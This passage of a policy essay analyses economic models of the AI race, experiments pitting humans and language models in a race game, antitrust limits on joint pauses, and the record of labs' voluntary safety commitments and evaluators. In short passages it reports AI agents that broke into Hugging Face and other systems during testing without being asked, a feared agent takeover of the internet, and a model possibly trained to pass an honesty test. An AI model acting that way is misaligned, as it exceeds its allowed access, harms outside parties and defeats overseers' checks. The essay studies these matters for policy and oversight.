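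A firm that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to rush. Suppose it believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Building AGI first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by $90 billion. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It lowers the value at which the firm will rush from $125 billion to $12.5 billion, and the more the firm fears a catastrophe, the further that value falls. If each firm believes its own AGI would be safer than the other's, at least one of them is wrong.

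The cancellation depends on a strong assumption. Tan's follower expects that if it waits, its rival will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. If the rival would also wait, holding back prevents the catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing. Tan's result is therefore best read as describing the last stage of a race, when each side is convinced that the other will not stop.

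Tan was writing about two countries, mainly the United States and China, and assumed that the follower would get almost nothing. The assumption about the follower's share matters as much as the one about the rival. With the first set of numbers above, the incentive to rush would disappear if the follower were sure of getting about 39 percent of the prize. Firms would then deploy only when it benefited them jointly. Tan suggests creating such a share by treaty. In a market where second place already pays well, a similar share may exist without a treaty.

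### Whether being first pays

All these models assume that a firm gains by getting ahead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute this for the contest between the United States and China, and much of their argument also applies to companies. They argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, because developers keep adding capabilities, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader's progress also advances its competitors.

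AI companies can benefit from their rivals' advances. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train their own models on a rival's answers. Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had done this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

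Early leads among Western firms have not lasted either. In September 2023, the economists Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of its competitors. A year later, 14 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. Customers are also not tied to one supplier. In a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, summarized by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, most reported using several companies' models at once.

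Some economists expect leads to last longer. Training a frontier model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, which favors large firms. Users also generate data that can improve the next model and so attract more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a large stock of training data matters less than it used to, because developers now compete to build better virtual environments in which models learn by practice.

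This evidence makes a permanent monopoly look unlikely, at least for now, and weakens Tan's assumption that the winner takes everything. OpenAI was first with a hugely popular chatbot, but by late 2026 Anthropic's revenue was higher. The evidence is much weaker support for the claim that firms have no reason to race. A company with the preferred model can earn tens of billions of dollars before anyone catches up, so even a few months' lead is valuable.

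Firms can also race without a finish line, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A firm's profit at every moment rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and when the hazard is low the firms race indefinitely. Leaks could add to the pressure, since a company whose lead lasts four months has to start rebuilding it almost at once. But rapid copying also makes it less worthwhile to spend heavily on getting ahead, as in Gan's case of complete openness. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a firm can earn before rivals copy its work.

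A lead could become permanent mainly because AI systems may help to build their successors. In Gan's scenario, researchers with the same computing power progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. A racing lab takes 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and only 3 to cover the second. A rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished, so a delay that makes little difference today could then lose a firm the market.

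Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will accelerate enough to secure such a lead. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity, and think competitors would catch up once their own systems began improving themselves. They may be right, but firms act on what they themselves expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the benefits of racing may be overestimated, and that when one competitor hurries, the others become more likely to race. A firm that overestimates the prize will cut its testing short to win it, and its rivals will see that it has sped up but not why.

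## When rival firms hold back together

A disaster at one frontier firm could ruin its rivals too, through the damage itself or the laws that followed. Defenders of private stewardship argue that competitors therefore have a selfish reason to be careful together. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without a government to make them.

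### Racing and pacing

In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed, g, below full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits.

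A firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance at the same speed.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position. If two firms are level at the threshold, they advance only as fast as safety does. If they are level but somewhat above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to draw level, while the leader chooses how long to keep advancing before it waits for its rival.

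In a made-up case, α is 40 percent a year, β is 30 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10 percent a year. If both go at half speed, it grows by 5 percent and there is no danger. Both racing therefore adds 5 percentage points to each firm's growth, which is worth the risk only if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.

The calculation changes if the rival will race whatever happens. A leader that slows to half speed then gives up 20 points of growth, so slowing down pays only if it avoids a hazard of more than 20 percent a year. This produces three regions:

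| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 5% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 20% a year | Only pacing |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At a hazard of 10 percent and a discount rate of 12 percent, pacing is worth about 70 percent more to each firm than racing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other races.

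This works even if neither firm cares about the public, though Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that did would find pacing easier. But because the limits depend only on profits, firms may race at a hazard that the public would find appalling. In the example, the firms race at a hazard of 4 percent a year, which gives a 33 percent probability of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh also show that cooperation can be dangerous, because under some conditions two firms can earn more by taking turns to develop beyond the threshold than by pacing.

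Whether firms pause also depends on their starting point. With a hazard of 10 percent, two evenly matched firms in the example will pause if safety takes less than about 4.3 years to catch up. If it takes longer, they keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while their existing models remained dangerous.

### What makes pacing easier or harder

Faster safety research favors pacing because it reduces the growth that firms give up. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits in the example would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2.5 and 10 percent. A higher hazard also favors pacing. Patience does too when the hazard grows as firms move further above the threshold, because patient owners give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race.

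The lower limit also falls when more of each firm's gain comes at its rival's expense. If β were 38 percent instead of 30, two racing firms would cancel most of each other's gains, and pacing would become possible at a hazard of only 1 percent.

Restraint is harder when firms can hide their models. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which firms see a rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A firm can then speed up in secret and build a lead. Once its rival notices and starts racing, both are at full speed, so the rival cannot close the gap. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In the example, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 6 percent only if the delay is shorter than about 11 months, while at 10 percent they could tolerate about four and a half years.

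This version assumes that an AI system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, which is doubtful for AI that might escape during testing. It also assumes that a disaster would end both firms' profits. Some disasters would, but after a smaller accident the rival might gain customers, and firms would then give the danger much less weight.

The most doubtful assumption is that both firms know how high the hazard is. If one firm in the example estimates it at 3 percent a year and the other at 15, the first will race, and the second will then race too, because 15 percent is below the upper limit. One overconfident firm can therefore end an arrangement its rival would have kept.

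Still, executives seem to become more cautious when danger is more visible. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported on a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that occurred while an AI system was autonomously trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said the industry might have to pace development.

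### Releasing too early or waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a finished system now or test it first and decide later. Releasing a system shows everyone whether it is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. The first firm to release a safe system keeps more than half the market.

For example, suppose that a safe system earns $100 billion per period for a firm with the whole market, while an unsafe one costs it $450 billion. The firms have built such similar systems that either both are safe or neither is, and there is a 20 percent chance that they are unsafe. Testing would settle the question, and a firm that releases first keeps 75 percent of the market. The expected profits are:

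- if both wait, $40 billion each
- if only one releases early, $50 billion for that firm and $20 billion for the other
- if both release early, $35 billion each

Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited.

Rival firms can also both hold back when tests show little about whether a system is safe. Suppose the tests show nothing, and there is a 30 percent chance that the system is unsafe, which would cost $400 billion. Suppose also that a firm that releases first keeps only 60 percent of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to lose $8 billion, while its rival learns from that release and expects to gain $28 billion. Neither firm goes first, even though each would expect to gain $10 billion if they released together.

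As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the firms in the model go from releasing too early to waiting longer than would maximize their joint profit. At still higher probabilities they also wait, but there waiting does maximize their joint profit. When a catastrophe would greatly harm others, the public usually does best if no firm releases early, so the extra waiting, a form of free-riding, may protect the public.

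Firms are more likely to release too early when their technology is similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits has more reason to fear losing customers to a successful rival. Sometimes each firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. Their model suits accidents that end when a company withdraws its product, but it is of little use for an engineered virus, which would keep spreading after a withdrawal.

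### When one firm slows down alone

Economists disagree about how much a firm can achieve by slowing down before its rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are the most hopeful. They expect rivals to follow a firm that convincingly commits to caution, which can leave all the firms better off. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that a government project designed to put safety first could have a similar effect on private developers.

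In Gan's model, how the other labs respond when one slows down depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. Each of the others has a better chance of winning, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But the others also compete more directly with each other, which pushes them to speed up. With two labs, there is only one other lab and so no competition among the others, and it slows too. With three, the others slow in response to slight restraint only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep anyway. With four, it must be worth more than eight times as much. Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so slight restraint by one doesn't change the others' speed.

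Greater restraint by one lab does slow the others, but modestly. If one of Gan's three labs cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 to 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent. If all three did so, it would fall to 52 percent. One lab acting alone thus achieves 30 percent of the reduction a common rule would, close to its one-third share of the labs. But its own chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 19 percent. If it slowed to the pace that is best for the three labs jointly, that chance would fall to about 1 percent. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, announced in November 2026, is a far milder step.

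Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. That result depends on labs choosing one speed for the whole period, so no lab can punish another for breaking the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so pacing can last.

A firm that can respond to its rival also loses less by testing the rival's intentions. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm slightly ahead slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both keep to the safe pace from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up only about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start. A firm that has borrowed heavily against rapid growth might lose much more from such a test.

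### How people behave in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play competing technology companies. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs. Every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

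The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. With a 90 percent maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each for two who always chose Safe.

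Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that individual attitudes to risk would matter. The results supported neither prediction. They then searched the data for other patterns and found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

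Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

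The opponent's last move mattered, which fits the idea that restraint depends on restraint by others. But the experiment does not test whether a shared danger makes people cautious, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 340 human records of play in the same game with 60 from each of seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 percent of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time.

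The models had no common response to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, as the human players tended to. It chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when leading and 33 percent when last. When the researchers told it to play a risk-loving executive, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Without such instructions, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time whatever its position. Pham and colleagues tested whether another model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for company executives in this game, and their choices may not reflect a strategy.

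### Checking on rivals at home and abroad

Firms that want to match each other's restraint need to know what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside each company and report on models before release, which would shorten the time a firm could cheat. The evaluators would need to see the largest training runs and enough of the research to notice progress that uses little computing power.

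More information can also make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that competitors who learn about each other's abilities can relax if they turn out to be far apart, but compete harder if they are nearly level. Evaluators could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a firm has kept to the agreed pace.

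Foreign rivals are harder to inspect, and American firms often say that if they don't build powerful AI, someone in China will. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a leader can safely pause while a rival catches up. A foreign competitor that is behind therefore limits how long American firms can pause, but doesn't make pausing pointless. The pause might be short, since DeepSeek needed only four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Once the foreign firm caught up, it would have to hold back too, and its government might not let outsiders check that it did.

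### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

An agreement among American firms to slow down could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offense.

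Other kinds of safety cooperation are easier to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models in 2025. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act prevents courts from automatically condemning qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Regulators withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, though firms can still ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan. Felstead suggests that Congress could permit temporary, reviewable pauses when a specific danger appears.

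In June 2026, after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead returned to the problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A firm that slows down on its own has made no agreement, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace simply by watching each other. But when both racing and pacing are possible, firms need a way to settle on pacing, and the obvious one is to announce their intentions.

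That has already led to a lawsuit. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in September 2026 of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may well fail, but it gives executives a reason to say less about their plans, which would make it harder for firms to trust one another.

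AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Others doubt that firms need one. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already offered a way to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Gan would treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

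### Why firms ask for common rules

Companies have also asked governments to regulate them all. Amodei has published an essay calling for collective action on AI, alongside an Anthropic proposal for a law on testing frontier models, and he has promised substantial money to support it. Companies may want common rules because, as Bueno de Mesquita suggested, these would relieve the competitive pressure on them.

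Critics think the firms want to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares safety rules shaped by AI companies to a generic-drug approval process that brand-name manufacturers have made too expensive for anyone to complete. It objects especially to restrictions on openly published models. These would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors but do little harm to Anthropic, because it does not publish the weights of its Claude models.

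Both motives would lead a firm to ask for rules, so the request itself is little evidence of its motive, and the details of the rules are more informative. An expensive test that every developer must pass would burden a start-up far more than a company with Anthropic's revenue. New York's law, by contrast, exempts smaller developers, so it gives incumbents no such advantage. A limit that slows every firm equally would preserve the leader's position, whereas under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy the leader waits while its rival catches up. A leading firm's support for a rule that made it wait would be much better evidence that it wanted to escape the race.

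A rule that protects incumbents might still reduce the danger, because labs in Gan's model race less hard when there are fewer of them. But it could also raise prices for the public, and even fewer people would decide how much risk everyone else must accept.

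## What happened to the voluntary safety commitments

Until governments agree on common rules, the public depends largely on frontier firms' promises. Critics predict that a firm will weaken a promise once keeping it would mean falling behind rivals. Firms have been making and rewriting safety promises since 2023, so that prediction can now be checked against their record.

### The White House commitments of 2023

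In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous flaws with outside help, share information about risks, let outsiders report weaknesses, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to study AI's harms to society, apply AI to society's biggest problems, and "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights. The commitments set no amounts or deadlines, so a company could do very little and still claim to have kept them.

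*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 52 percent in the first version and 54 percent in the published version. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

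These scores measure disclosure rather than behavior. A company might protect its model weights well and say nothing about it, since attackers could use the details. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, only that outsiders couldn't tell whether it had. The study also gives little support to the idea that competition weakens companies' commitments, since OpenAI was competing as hard as any of them and scored highest. OpenAI may have scored well because it had more staff to write reports than the smaller companies did.

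An earlier review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. Several people told the site that the commitments were still a good first step, because companies could adopt them faster than Congress could pass a law, and because officials could see how possible rules worked in practice.

### The Seoul commitments and the missing reports

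At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company would choose its own thresholds and decide for itself whether it had reached them.

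xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these policies. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report and published one in August, along with a fuller framework that was six months late. The framework contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent.

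xAI's reason was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. That might mean that xAI had begun to take its rule seriously, or only that it had trained the model to pass the test.

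Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. The company described the first release as experimental. In August, *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated a mode of Gemini 3 called Deep Think. The update scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model. The spokesperson later said Google had also run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report.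 Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

A late report is weak evidence of competitive pressure, because writing one costs little compared with training a model. Google says it ran the extra tests, so the delay only kept the public from checking them before the launch. The xAI case fits the critics' prediction better, because following the company's own rule would have kept a finished product off the market.

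### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests for severe risks. OpenAI wrote in the new version that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

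OpenAI argued that its own precautions protect the public less once someone else has released a dangerous system. If criminals can already get help with a virus from one chatbot, locking down a second one achieves less. This is reasonable for any single firm, but if every firm follows the same reasoning, safeguards could settle just above those of the least careful serious competitor.

Anthropic had put a similar exception in its policy six months earlier. It reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, and said it would then press the US government to act. So by the spring of 2025, two of the leading firms had made their promises depend partly on what rivals did.

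Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing other commitments, because the new framework no longer required safety tests of models that customers had trained further. He and others also criticized OpenAI in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the company's first model rated "High" for cyberattack ability, and under the framework that rating should have triggered safeguards against a model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Adler and Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear.

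In that dispute, OpenAI interpreted part of the framework in its own favor, without using its clause about rivals. No outside body could overrule it before the release.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any law required one. The company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of danger and adequate safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic later described the promise in the October 2024 version as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

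The company then loosened several smaller promises. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024 and afterwards extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat levels. In May 2025 it decided that its stricter security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, arguing that the threats it was guarding against did not depend on that kind of theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

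Each change had a plausible technical reason, and Anthropic also made some rules stricter. The March 2025 version added thresholds for weapons and for AI research. But by early 2026 the company was finding it hard to show that its models were below the research threshold. On 10 February it wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promises to delay now appear in an appendix on competitors:

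| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
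| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that worries critics most. The promise for a company in the lead may also rarely apply. Amodei has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and it is unclear whether a few months is a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little about its rivals to be sure the second situation has arisen.

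Anthropic said it gave up the promise because, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protection, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that "this situation has not yet arisen", so no rival had yet forced it to choose. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

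Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for changing it. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down, so the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led the company to make unreasonable judgments. Still, the pressure is a serious argument for the new version, which lets staff report a danger without stopping the company's work. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and sends some of these reports to outside reviewers. But a frank report protects people only if somebody acts on it, and the old policy at least specified what should happen next.

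Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies. In Axios's *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he says that they stalled regulation for years and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law.

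People disagree about whether Anthropic ever promised to stop even if its competitors did not. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant pointed out that early writing about such policies presented them mainly as a way to influence governments and allowed for escape clauses. Another replied that "we will delay" would be an odd way to say "we will delay if the others do". Anthropic's own account supports the second participant, since the company wrote that its earlier policy applied regardless of what other developers did.

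### New promises in the fall of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several companies broke into outside systems during testing. The companies then began to promise more.

As its first response, the federal government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House in early August to settle how it would review frontier models, but it kept the resulting voluntary rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish them. While the rules remain secret, the public cannot tell whether companies are following them.

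In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for pacing AI development. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

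Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and he wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the nonprofit METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

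Embedded evaluators could make other promises easier to check, because they may see a company break a rule before it releases a model. But they still depend on the companies' goodwill, as Karpf objected, and neither arrangement lets them stop a training run.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a document of about one page. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as explained by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

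- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks this monitoring
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The safety accord signed by Trump and six AI companies rests on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said the firms should police themselves.

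The accord is stronger than the Seoul promise in that it includes outside audits and a board committee, but it has an important weakness by comparison because it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. It also doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still decide how much oversight they receive.

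Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined, but Google and Meta did not, and neither did the American and Chinese governments. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The pledge has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a company could keep it without changing anything it does.

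### Anthropic's six-week delay

The most costly step may have been a delay that no published rule required. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision, and he said the company would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making models more capable.

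Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because Anthropic could lose valuable time while the world gains very little. Its smaller research projects continue during the delay, and its rivals have not stopped.

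Nobody outside Anthropic yet knows how much the delay sets it back. If the finished model arrives six weeks late, that is a real sacrifice. In Gan's model, a delay of that length would cut a lab's chance of winning the prize against two equal rivals from 33 percent to about 31 percent. But Anthropic may lose much less if it uses the time for experiments that make the training run more efficient.

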